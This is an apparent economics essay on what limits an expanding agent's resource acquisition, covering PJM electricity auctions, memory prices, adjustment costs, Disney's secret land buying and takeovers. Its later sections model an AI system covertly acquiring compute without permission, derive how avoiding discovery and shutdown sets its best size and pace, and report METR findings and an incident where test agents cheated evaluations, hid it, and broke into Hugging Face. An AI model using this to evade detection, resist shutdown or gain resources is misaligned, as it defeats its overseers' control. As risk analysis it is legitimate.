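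Four years of high prices brought little new generating capacity. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame difficulty getting permits and sites, and a worldwide shortage of power plant equipment. They also blame the auction, which guarantees a price for only one year, although a power plant takes decades to pay off. Investors don't know what rules PJM will adopt next or how many of the planned data centres will open. PJM expects its summer peak demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, and data centres account for most of the uncertainty in that forecast.

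### What an extra megawatt costs everyone

Prices might have risen without AI, so Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, reran the 2025/26 auction without data centres' load to find out how much they had contributed. The bill came to about $5.4 billion instead of $14.7 billion, so data centres had added $9.3 billion, or 174 percent. For 2027/28, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion bill to data centres.

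At the clearing price of $269.92 a day, one megawatt costs $98,521 a year. The added $9.3 billion would have paid for nearly 95,000 megawatts at that price, about 70 percent of all the capacity that PJM bought. Data centres used far less. If they accounted for a tenth of that capacity, an illustrative figure, each of their megawatts added about seven times its own price to the region's bill. Most of the added $9.3 billion came from paying a higher price for capacity that PJM would have bought anyway.

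The latest auction, for 2028/29, allows a similar calculation at the top of the supply curve. PJM has capped the price since the 2026/27 auction and rejects any offer above the cap, which was $325 for 2028/29. In a simulation of the same auction without the cap, the price is near $555 and the bill is $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. (That total is more than $555 for every megawatt offered, so some parts of the region would presumably have paid a higher price.) Sellers offered 139,595 megawatts in all and PJM bought 138,318, so removing the cap could have added at most 1,277 megawatts.

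The region would thus have paid $13.3 billion more for 1,277 extra megawatts, or about $28,500 per megawatt-day, some fifty times the $555 price. Because PJM buys for a whole region, the formula for a sole buyer applies. The supply elasticity between the two prices is roughly 0.02, and at that elasticity the formula gives 51 times the price.

### Who pays for it

No data centre would have faced that marginal cost. A data centre that uses one percent of the region's capacity pays roughly one percent of the bill, including one percent of whatever its own arrival adds, and the other customers pay the rest.

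The monitor found that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total for 2025/26. Suppose again that they made up a tenth of the load and paid a tenth of the total. Other customers then paid $13.2 billion, compared with $5.4 billion if there had been no data centres. On these assumptions, other customers bore $7.9 billion, or 84 percent, of the cost that data centres added.

This is a simplification. PJM warns that its totals do not equal what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have contracts that shield them from the auction price. But Lahvis and colleagues describe New Jersey households as fully exposed to PJM's prices, and average electricity bills there were 17 to 20 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, partly because of the capacity auction.

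Whether costs stop an expanding agent depends more on its own share than on the total, because it does not count costs that fall on others. The electricity supply curve in PJM's region can be nearly vertical while the price each data centre pays hardly depends on its own decisions. Similarly, a family that puts off buying a laptop because memory is expensive bears part of the cost of the AI build-out, but no cloud company counts that cost when it orders memory.

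The people who do bear the cost may vote, sue, or oppose a new data centre in their town, which would make later bundles harder to get. They can also change who pays. Lahvis and colleagues recommend that regulators assign the costs and risks of serving data centres to data centres, and New Jersey passed a law in 2026 to begin doing so. A rule that charged each new data centre for the full rise in the region's bill would bring the data centre's marginal cost much closer to the region's.

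### When the price can't rise

A price cap hides how scarce something is. PJM's auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement, leaving a reserve of 14.7 percent instead of the 20 percent it wanted. PJM says it may still be able to serve everyone, but with more risk. Customers who paid $325 therefore got a less dependable supply than the auction was meant to buy.

The cap caused at most a fifth of that gap in that auction, because PJM would still have been more than 5,500 megawatts short if it had accepted every offer at any price. The cap's main effect was to save customers $13.3 billion. Its effect over several years may be larger, since PJM notes that a cap can discourage investment, but Lahvis and colleagues doubt that higher prices for one year at a time would have brought many new plants.

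When price does not decide who gets scarce power, another method must. PJM's rules require a backstop auction if three regular auctions in a row end more than one percentage point below the target reserve, and the latest was the second in a row to do so. PJM is also working on a scheme called connect and manage. It would let a large new customer that brings no power supply of its own connect before there is enough capacity to serve it at all times, provided the customer cuts its use when the grid runs short.

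For a buyer, such a condition is part of the acquisition cost. A data centre that has to shut down on the hottest afternoons of the year gets less from its megawatts than one with a firm supply, even if both pay $325. The formula p(1 + 1/ε) does not capture this cost. Under a binding cap, the price of the next megawatt stays the same until no more are available, and the buyer then has to wait, accept interruptions or pay to build a power plant.

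Memory prices have no official cap, but many buyers have negotiated one. 第一财经, in *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), reports TrendForce's estimate that price ceilings in long-term agreements apply to nearly half of all DRAM purchases. Here too, buyers now compete over quantity, and Counterpoint's analysts describe customers trying to secure an allocation rather than haggling over price.

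The ceilings may have made the shortage worse for other buyers. TrendForce reports that the North American cloud companies ordered more server memory after concluding their agreements, and that these orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. When its own order pushes the price up, a large buyer with a ceiling on most of its purchases pays the increase only on the rest, so it has less reason to be cautious about ordering more.

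### One buyer in a steep market

These figures describe whole markets, and supply can be very steep for all the buyers together but almost flat for each of them. Taken at face value, the DRAM figures imply a supply elasticity of about one sixth if shipments grew as Counterpoint projected. A 20 percent fall in phones and computers against a price 3.8 times as high implies that the other buyers' demand elasticity is also about one sixth. The residual supply formula then puts marginal cost at 1.03 times the price for a buyer with one percent of the market, 1.3 times for one with ten percent, and three times for one with half. The true multiples for AI companies are probably higher, because many of the other buyers are rival AI companies, which have not been cutting back. Even so, a cloud company that buys a few percent of the world's memory has little reason to buy less to keep the price down.

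Such a company still faces a price that its rivals have helped to push up. Memory would get cheaper if all of them stopped expanding, but if only one did, the others would soon buy what it left. The fourfold rise in the price of memory is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a single agent grew while everyone else stayed the same size, and it doesn't show how many bundles that agent could buy before its own purchases began to raise prices.

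What a particular buyer pays can also differ from the market average. Microsoft attributed only about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to higher component prices. If it had spent 47 percent of that budget on memory, which is TrendForce's estimated average for large cloud companies, and paid four times the old price, higher memory prices alone would have added about $67 billion. Microsoft made its estimate in April, before prices had finished rising. It may also buy less memory than its competitors or have better contracts. TrendForce notes that SK hynix's prices rose more slowly than other makers' because of its long-term agreements, so some of its customers were paying much less than the market average.

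## The cost of buying quickly

Memory and electricity became so expensive in 2025 and 2026 partly because buyers wanted much more of both within a year or two. The same increase spread over ten years would probably have cost far less. Adjustment cost is the extra cost of growing fast, on top of the cost of being large. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that grows quickly usually also becomes large. But adjustment costs slow an agent's growth, rather than limiting its eventual size as the cost of being large does.

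### Penrose's limit

The economist Edith Penrose built a theory of the firm on this distinction in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She argued that a firm has no best size, but that there is a limit to how fast it can grow. Mahoney (2009) summarises her reasoning in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*. Expansion takes managers who know the firm and have worked together. A firm can hire capable people from outside, but they lack this experience, and its present managers must spend time training them. The firm's present managers therefore limit how many new ones it can absorb. A firm that exceeds this limit still grows, but it becomes less efficient. Once the new managers know their jobs, the firm's managers have time to plan the next expansion.

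The time needed to train managers limits a firm's percentage rate of growth. If ten managers can train ten more in two years, a thousand can train a thousand more in the same time, and the firm can keep doubling every two years.

The theory implies that the number of managers should grow somewhat faster than the firm. Gander (2010) tested this in *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited* and found support for it in American data for 2003 to 2006. But four years is a short period, and growing firms may add managers for other reasons, such as needing more layers of supervision.

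The limit also depends on how quickly people learn. A copy of a trained AI model starts with everything the original had learned, so an operation run by AI could add experienced managers much faster than the firms Penrose studied. The new managers would still need time to get to know new sites, suppliers and human staff.

### A formula for haste

In 1967 Robert Lucas added adjustment costs to the standard mathematical theory of the firm. He showed that if each increase in a firm's growth rate costs more than the one before, a competitive firm with constant returns has a definite growth rate, even though it has no definite size.

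In the simplest version, an agent that adds i bundles a month pays (γ/2)i² a month on top of their price, where γ measures how expensive haste is. An agent that acquires K bundles over T months at an even pace adds K/T a month, so the haste costs it

(γ/2)(K/T)² × T = γK²/(2T).

Buying at an even pace costs the least, because a busy month adds more to the cost than a quiet month saves. Doubling the number of bundles, K, quadruples the cost, and doubling the time, T, halves it. If the agent doubles both, it pays twice as much for twice as many bundles, so the cost per bundle depends only on the pace.

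Suppose γ is $2 and each bundle is priced at $100. Acquiring 100 bundles in ten months then costs $10,000 for the bundles and $1,000 for haste. Doing it in five months raises the cost of haste to $2,000, and in one month to $10,000, as much as the bundles cost.

Fumio Hayashi's 1982 model measures pace relative to what the firm already has. If k is its present stock, the monthly cost in a common version of the model is (γ/2)(i/k)²k. A firm ten times as large can then add ten times as many bundles in a month for ten times the cost, whereas the simpler formula would make it pay a hundred times as much. In this version the firm's best rate of growth is

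i/k = (q − 1)/γ,

where q is the value of an installed bundle divided by its purchase price. If bundles become more valuable, the firm grows faster, but nothing in the formula tells it to stop at any particular size.

These formulas give very different predictions for an expanding agent. Under Hayashi's, an agent that doubles in size every year pays the same extra cost per bundle for buying quickly each time. Under the simpler formula, that extra cost doubles with each doubling in size, so the agent must eventually slow down. Hayashi's formula suits costs that arise inside the agent, such as training managers, because the capacity to train grows with the agent. But a chip factory doesn't grow just because one of its customers does, so the simpler formula is more accurate for costs that arise at suppliers.

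### How a large order moves a price

The most precise measurements of the cost of large orders come from stock markets, where exchanges record every order. Albert Kyle explained in 1985 why buying raises a share's price even when nothing about production has changed. In his model, some traders know what the share is worth, and others trade for unrelated reasons. Dealers see only the combined orders, so they take heavy buying as a sign that the share may be worth more and raise the price in proportion.

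In the simplest version of Kyle's model, each share bought raises the price by half the ratio of the standard deviation of the share's value to the standard deviation of uninformed trading. If these standard deviations are $2 and 100,000 shares, an order for 50,000 shares raises the price by 50 cents. With many rounds of trading, an informed trader does best to buy gradually, so that their purchases are hard to tell from everyone else's.

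Measurements show that the price rises less than in proportion to large orders. The usual formula is the square-root law,

impact = Yσ√(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the order, V is the number of shares that change hands in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility (how much its price typically moves in a day) and Y is a constant near one.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on nearly eight years of orders from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They treated a trader's unbroken run of purchases, or of sales, as one large order. Across 2,299 samples of heavily traded stocks, price impact grew on average as order size to the power 0.489. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated data that followed an exact square root, so the small gap from one half comes from the method. The exponent was also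 close to one half for individual traders, however they traded.

The constant Y varied more. Its average was 0.842 across stocks but 1.501 across traders.

Suppose a stock costs $100 a share, has a daily volatility of 2 percent, and trades a million shares a day. With Y at 0.842, an order for 100,000 shares raises the price by 0.842 × 2% × √0.1, or about 53 cents. If the price rises with the square root of the number of shares bought so far, the buyer pays on average two thirds of that increase per share, so the order costs about $35,500 more than it would have at the original price. An order four times as large raises the price twice as much and adds eight times the extra cost, or $284,000. Under the quadratic formula, the larger order's extra cost would have been sixteen times the smaller one's.

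Under the square-root law, spreading a large order over more days doesn't reduce the extra cost, because the law has no term for time. Over ten days, volume is ten times as large as in one day and volatility is about √10 times as large, and the two changes cancel out. Waiting between separate orders does help if the price falls back in the meantime. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), another analysis of Tokyo data, finds that the effect of each small order within a large one fades with the square root of the time since it. If the price returned all the way to $100 each time, four separate orders for 100,000 shares would cost $142,000 extra in total, half as much as the single large order.

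The same paper presents its results as evidence that the law arises mechanically, from how orders are matched on an exchange, rather than from what traders infer about each other. If so, a buyer with no private information still moves the price.

The square-root law does not extend to an agent that buys most of a market. Sato and Kanazawa included only stocks with more than 100,000 large orders in about four years, or roughly a hundred a day, so the average order was at most about one percent of a day's trading. Shares also stay available after someone buys them, since their owners will often sell for slightly more, whereas a company that installs chips in a data centre takes them off the market.

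The square-root law would greatly understate the cost of expansion if it were applied to such a buyer. Under the law, each further unit raises the price by less than the one before, so an order a hundred times as large moves the price only ten times as far. But the residual supply curve becomes steeper as a buyer's share of the market grows.

### Time to build a factory

When demand rises, producers can at first do little more than run their existing factories harder. Given several years, they can build new ones, so supply is usually more elastic in the long run than in the short run. A big buyer may therefore pay much more if it buys quickly. Suppose the only buyer of an input wants twice as much, and the supply elasticity is 0.5 within a year and 2 over five years. If the buyer doubles its purchases within a year, the price quadruples and the marginal acquisition cost reaches twelve times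 the original price. If it waits five years, the price rises by 41 percent and the marginal acquisition cost is about 2.1 times the original price.

Economists have tried to measure the short-run elasticity by studying tax breaks for firms that buy equipment. A tax break raises demand, which should raise equipment prices if the supply curve is steep. In *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, Goolsbee (1997) found that a 10 percent tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, so sellers captured between a third and two thirds of the benefit. The effect lasted several years and implied a short-run supply elasticity of about 1.

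Later studies have mostly failed to confirm this. Whelan (1999) argued that the tax breaks coincided with increases in equipment makers' own costs, and found no effect on prices after accounting for those costs. House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, reproduced Goolsbee's result with the original data, but the effect shrank with revised figures and more years. In their estimates, a tax break worth 1 percent of the price raised equipment purchases by about 2 percent and American production by about 1 percent, with imports supplying much of the difference.

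Buying quickly may raise a firm's costs even if market prices stay the same, as Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro argue in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*. A machine that lasts for decades is worth nearly the same whether a firm buys it this year or next, so firms rush to buy while a temporary tax break lasts. They keep buying until the full cost of an installed machine has risen by as much as the tax break saves. If the market price hardly moves, most of that rise must come from costs inside the buying firms, such as disruption during installation.

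I would expect AI chips to behave more like Goolsbee's equipment than like the later averages.

Goolsbee found that prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs and little competition from imports. Memory makers have long backlogs, and when demand for memory rises worldwide, there are no outside suppliers to import from.

### What chip makers have managed so far

In July 2026 Samsung forecast that the memory shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and continue through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). By October, SK hynix was warning that it could last through 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Both memory makers know their own factories best, but they also gain if customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts.

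Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, attributes the delay in adding capacity to increasingly complex manufacturing processes. The companies do not lack money. SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, but it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter alone.

Memory makers also have reason to fear building too much. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' worries that heavy spending would eventually lead to oversupply. As with power plants, a high price today does not justify a new factory if demand may soon fall. Long contracts reduce that risk. SK hynix has contracts for more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year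 deals. A patient buyer can therefore give producers a reason to build by committing to future purchases, rather than just waiting for supply to grow.

The supply of computing power has grown much faster than the supply of memory. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

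Computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year while the memory supply grows perhaps 10 to 25 percent, because AI companies have taken memory from makers of phones and computers, and because newer chips do more work. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the number of AI chips that Broadcom shipped for Google rose by about 65 percent, but their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agent that needs computing power, regardless of how many chips provide it, therefore faces a flatter supply curve than the memory figures suggest.

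As with memory, these growth rates are not supply elasticities. Supply also hasn't caught up with demand. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### A patient agent and a hurried one

Suppose an agent wants computing power equal to half of what chip makers sell this quarter. If it buys everything at once, it takes 50 percent of the market. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spreading the purchase over four quarters reduces its share to about 9 percent of sales in that period, and spreading it over eight reduces it to about 2.5 percent. With both elasticities at 0.5, as in the earlier table, the buyer-size formula gives a marginal cost of 1.67 times the price for buying at once, 1.09 times for buying over four quarters and 1.03 times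 for buying over eight.

Waiting does not protect the agent from price rises that other buyers cause in the meantime.

How long an agent should wait depends on what delay costs it. Return to the agent that wants 100 bundles with γ at $2, and suppose each month of delay costs it w dollars. The total cost of haste and delay is γK²/(2T) + wT, which is lowest when

T = K√(γ/(2w)).

An agent might estimate w from the risk of being shut down. If its operation is worth $10,000 and there is a one percent chance each month that someone shuts it down before it has all its bundles, delay costs about $100 a month. The agent should then take ten months and pay $1,000 for haste. If the risk rises to four percent a month, it should take five months and pay $2,000. Fear of a rival buyer also gives the agent reason to buy faster, as does the greater risk of being discovered when buying takes longer.

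An agent with no such fears can take as long as it likes, so haste adds very little to its costs. Even a hurried agent pays the same amount per bundle however many it buys, as long as w stays the same. To buy twice as many bundles, it takes twice as long and pays twice as much. But w is likely to grow with the operation, because a larger agent has more to lose and may alarm its rivals more. The agent then does best to buy faster, which makes each bundle cost more.

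Haste can also be self-defeating when rivals share a supplier with fixed capacity. If two agents each raise their bids to get ahead of the other, they may end up paying more for the same number of chips, with the extra money going to the supplier. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix kept about 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit.

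## Discovery by sellers and by authorities

Buying slowly keeps prices down only until sellers work out the buyer's plan. They may then raise their prices even if the buyer wants no more than before. Other acquisitions fail if someone who would stop the whole operation learns of them.

### The land under Disney World

In the 1960s, according to The Walt Disney Company, seven of its officials secretly bought more than 27,440 acres in central Florida under the name Project X. The purchases took 18 months and covered an area twice the size of Manhattan. The company paid an average of less than $200 an acre, so the whole site cost at most about $5.5 million.

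County records cited in *Disney selling 2086 prime acres for 24 cents per sf* (2002) also give an average of $200 an acre, paid to 100 private owners. A broker who helped assemble the land remembered $350 an acre, which would put the total at about $9.6 million.

The buyer's spokesman first confirmed the purchases without naming the company or its industry. Land around the "mystery tract" then began to sell for more than the average price, the Orlando Sentinel reported. On October 24, 1965, the Orlando Sentinel (1965) named Disney, and the company let Florida's governor confirm the story the next day. Shortly after the governor's announcement, a nearby acre sold for $131,000. *Land speculators play Disney's money machine*, a 1971 magazine article, describes hotel chains and oil companies paying $75,000 an acre or more, up to 500 times the land's 1965 price.

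These prices are a poor guide to what Disney would have paid without secrecy, so they don't show that secrecy cut its land costs several hundredfold. They were for the best spots beside a park that was certain to open, and they were high because Disney was coming. If every owner had known of the plan at the start and asked for $75,000 an acre, Disney would have built somewhere else.

The price Disney itself paid after the news came out is a better guide. One family with ten acres asked for $100,000 in 1966. Disney refused and eventually paid about $15,000, or $1,500 an acre, more than seven times its earlier average. At that price, the whole site would have cost about $41 million. If the news had come out when Disney had bought half the land, the other half would have cost about $20.6 million at that price, bringing the total to about $23 million, some four times what Disney paid.

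A leak's cost depends on when it happens. Early on, the buyer can still walk away, which limits what owners can ask. Later, the buyer is committed but has little left to buy. By the time the spokesman made his announcement, Disney was two days from closing its options (rights to buy at an agreed price) on the last two sizable pieces. A leak probably does the most damage in between, when the buyer has spent too much to leave and still needs a lot of land.

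This cost is separate from the price effect in the formula p(1 + 1/ε), which depends on how much the buyer buys. Disney's ten acres in 1966 were a tiny purchase, but they cost more because the owners knew who wanted them.

### Owners who hold out

A buyer that needs every plot on a site also faces what economists call a holdout, even if its plans were never secret. Suppose ten neighbouring plots are worth $100,000 each on their own but $1.5 million together, because a developer could put one large building on them. Once the developer has bought nine, they are worth only $900,000 without the last. The last plot is therefore worth up to $600,000 to the developer, and its owner can ask for nearly that much.

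Every owner wants to sell last, because the last one can ask for the most. If all ten ask for $160,000, far less than the last owner could hope for, the plots cost $1.6 million in total and the developer gives up. Nobody gains, although the land was worth half a million dollars more as a single site than as separate plots.

Brooks and Lutz (2016), in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, measured how much this matters in Los Angeles. They reasoned that without holdouts and similar obstacles, land bought to combine with other land should sell for no more than land bought for other uses. They found that it sells for 15 to 40 percent more. In the example, a premium of that size would give the owners $150,000 to $400,000 of the $500,000 gain and leave the rest to the developer.

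The premium probably understates the cost, because it is measured from completed sales and so leaves out projects that holdouts stopped. The American Economic Association's account of the study describes developers who redrew their plans and built a shopping mall around three sides of a woman's house. It adds that developers can't always do this, and that a city stays more spread out than it should when profitable projects fall through.

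Holdouts arise only where an input has no good substitute. Memory chips of the same type are interchangeable, so a seller who asks too much loses the sale. But there may be no good substitute for a plot in the middle of a building site or a permit that only one town can grant. An agent may therefore find most of the inputs it needs easy to buy and meet holdouts only over land and permits.

### Shareholders who keep their shares

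A company is one of the largest bundles of resources an agent can buy, since it comes with staff, equipment and contracts already in place. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed why a buyer may be unable to take over a badly run company cheaply, improve it and keep the gain when the company has many small shareholders.

Suppose a share is worth $100 under the present managers and would be worth $150 under a buyer who offers $120. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed does better by refusing the offer and keeping a share that will be worth $150. If all the shareholders think this way, nobody sells and the bid fails. The buyer can succeed only by offering $150, but then makes no profit from the improvement and loses whatever the bid cost.

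A small shareholder refuses to sell because one sale makes no difference to the outcome. This is almost the opposite of a holdout's reason, since the owner of the last plot has power because the developer can't do without it. If a company has so few owners that some of them know their decision could make the bid fail, those owners have a reason to accept less than $150.

Grossman and Hart also studied rules that a company could adopt in advance to make takeovers possible. If its charter let a successful buyer keep $30 of the improvement on each share that others still held, those shares would be worth only $120 after the takeover, so the offer of $120 could succeed.

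A buyer can also profit from the shares it buys before anyone knows of its plans. If it has quietly bought 50,000 shares at $100, it gains $2.5 million on them even if it pays the full $150 for all the others. But this works only while sellers are unaware of the plans. *Activism and Takeovers* restates the argument that dispersed shareholders sell only at a price that includes the improvement they expect.

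Sellers who know of an agent's plan can take much or all of the gain from it. The improvement that makes a bundle of resources worth more to the agent then also raises its price. This seriously limits growth by takeover, but it applies less to an agent that builds its own operation from standard parts.

### When discovery means losing everything

Disney bought land from about 100 owners. If each deal had carried a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret, the chance of keeping it through all of them would have been about 37 percent. But a leak would only have made the remaining land more expensive, and Disney would have kept what it already owned.

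Now consider an agent that would lose everything if the authorities found out, such as a smuggler or an AI system running on computers it has no permission to use. Let h be the risk that each additional bundle adds of losing the whole operation. The chance of keeping k bundles is then e^(−hk). If each bundle is worth v, the expected value of the holding is

vk·e^(−hk).

The first factor, vk, grows steadily with the number of bundles, while the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, v·e^(−hk)(1 − hk), to zero gives k = 1/h. If h is 1 percent, the best size is 100 bundles:

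| Bundles acquired | Chance of keeping them | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 19.5 |
| 50 | 61% | 30.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 36.8 |
| 200 | 14% | 27.1 |
| 400 | 2% | 7.3 |

Each bundle does as much work as the one before, so the operation has constant returns to scale, and nothing in the model makes bundles scarce or expensive. The agent stops acquiring them because each new bundle puts all the earlier ones at risk. An agent with 50 bundles that acquires another gains one but takes a 1 percent risk of losing the 50, an average loss of half a bundle. At 100 bundles, the average loss is one bundle, which cancels the gain.

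The best size doesn't depend on v. With a steep supply curve, an agent that learns to get ten times as much from each bundle can afford to pay more for bundles, so it grows larger. Here the same improvement also makes its existing bundles ten times as valuable, so it has ten times as much to lose, which exactly cancels the added incentive to grow.

If the agent also has to pay for its bundles, its best size depends on v again but stays below the same ceiling of 100 bundles. Suppose each bundle costs half of v and the agent doesn't get the money back if it loses the operation. Its best size is then about 31 bundles. If v rises tenfold while the price stays the same, the best size rises to about 88, and a further tenfold rise in v brings it to about 99.

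An agent that has other things to lose should stop sooner. If it would also lose assets worth L when discovered, the best size falls to 1/h − L/v. With assets worth 40 bundles it should acquire 60 bundles, and with assets worth 100 or more it should not start at all. This may help explain why large, legitimate companies have more reason to avoid such ventures than people with nothing to lose. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon might be closer to having nothing to lose.

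### What the ceiling depends on

The model assumes that twice as many bundles are worth twice as much. If the value of the whole operation instead grows as k^n, the best size is n/h. Increasing returns raise this size, but usually not by much. It rises from 100 to 107 at n = 1.07, the degree of returns that Kariel and Savagar estimated for British transport, storage and communication. It falls to 50 at n = 0.5, which would describe an agent that quickly runs out of useful work.

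Some goals require an operation of a certain size, and anything smaller achieves nothing. An agent that needed 300 bundles for such a goal might accept a 95 percent chance of losing everything to get them. The calculation shows what is best on average for an agent that values each bundle equally, so it is not a safe upper limit on what a desperate or single-minded agent would try.

Operations often take a while to discover, so the risk may come from holding bundles as well as from acquiring them. If each bundle adds a risk of 0.1 percent for every month the agent holds it, an agent that needs its bundles for ten months faces a total risk of 1 percent per bundle, and its best size is 100 bundles. If it needs them for 100 months, its best size is only 10. An agent in a hurry can therefore be larger than a patient one, which is the reverse of what adjustment costs alone would suggest.

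The most important assumption is that one discovery exposes the whole operation. If each bundle instead had a 1 percent chance of being lost to the authorities without affecting the others, the agent would expect to keep 99 percent of any number it acquired, and the ceiling would disappear. If one discovery in ten exposed everything and the other nine each exposed only one bundle, the risk to the whole operation would be 0.1 percent per bundle, and the best size would rise to about 1,000.

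Applying the model therefore requires two numbers, the chance of discovery and the share of discoveries that expose everything. Both are hard to measure because undiscovered operations do not appear in the records, so even a long list of discovered cases would not show what fraction of the total it covers.

### AI agents outside human control

AI researchers have discussed this kind of expansion for several years. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined autonomous replication and adaptation as the extent to which a system can, without human help, make money, use it to buy more computing power, and install and improve copies of itself on new machines. The definition doesn't require the system to be able to escape from its developer, since someone else might release it.

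Researchers have since argued over how large such a population of copies could become. Sceptics say that the more work the agents do, the easier they are to find and shut down, and that it should be fairly easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Others doubt that even a concerted worldwide effort could find every copy. But they grant that such an effort could limit the agents' scale, and they don't expect the agents to get as much computing power as a well-funded company. Both sides can therefore accept that discovery would make it hard for the population to become large, and they disagree mainly about whether a small one could survive.

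The size of the best models also makes small operations harder. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a frontier model acting on its own would first have to copy or recreate its weights, the large set of numbers that make up the model. It might also need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than a smaller model. In the discovery model, each copy would then be a bigger bundle and probably more visible. If each copy added a 5 percent risk of discovery instead of 1 percent, the best size would be 20 copies instead of 100.

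An agent already running inside an AI company starts with the weights and hardware in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this case with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its findings in May 2026. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for AI agents that operate without any human knowing about it or having approved it. Its *Progress Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the four companies' agents were able to launch a minimal one and had a motive for doing so. They could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

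This matches the discovery model fairly well. Small deployments were plausible and large ones were not, which METR attributes to detection and shutdown rather than a shortage of chips. One discovery on a company's own computers can also expose a great deal, because the company controls the machines and can then search all of them.

METR's evidence on detection is mixed. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Those monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models did their hard thinking in text that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very difficult to defeat the monitors as the researcher did. METR also found that these models were much weaker at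 stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. However, it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Such an agent might take the resources it needs for a task without trying to accumulate more.

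### Later evidence

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony about the incident from METR's president, Chris Painter. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide this. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal the agents had pursued.

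Seven hundred agents working together is more than the word "minimal" suggests. But OpenAI had started the agents and supplied their computing power, so this was not quite the rogue deployment that METR had described. The agents did not have to acquire computing power themselves, and this kind of expansion depends on that step. People did find out, but only after the agents had broken into another company.

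The incident does suggest that agents can coordinate in large numbers before anyone stops them, so a developer should not assume that h is high just because an operation is big. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that policymakers do not know how many such incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them.

METR ran another risk assessment exercise between August and October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its reviews from that autumn cover only Anthropic's own risk report, whereas the May study covered four companies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on that report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)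 drew on extensive non-public data and judged catastrophic risks from the mid-July models to be low. That review dealt with AI that speeds up AI research, not with rogue deployments, and METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The ceiling of 1/h may rise as AI systems improve, because an agent that became better at avoiding detection would have a lower h, and halving h doubles the best size. Better monitoring would raise h and lower the ceiling. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between outside evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

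## Resistance from people, firms and states

A town, company or government that learns of an agent's plans can raise its price, but it can also refuse to sell, get the rules changed, or fight. A supply curve leaves out these other responses because it is the same for every buyer. People who resist choose their response based on who the buyer is and what they expect it to do next.

Let C be the agent's total acquisition cost, k the number of bundles it has, and y the effort that others put into stopping it. Then

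marginal acquisition cost = ∂C/∂k + (∂C/∂y)(dy/dk).

The first term is the cost of one more bundle if everyone else carries on as before, including the price effect. The second term is the change in cost that occurs because the AI's growth affects how hard others resist. It is zero in an anonymous market, positive when growth alarms people, and negative when growth makes them give up. Sometimes no finite cost is enough because the owner refuses to sell at any price.

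### Towns that refuse data centres

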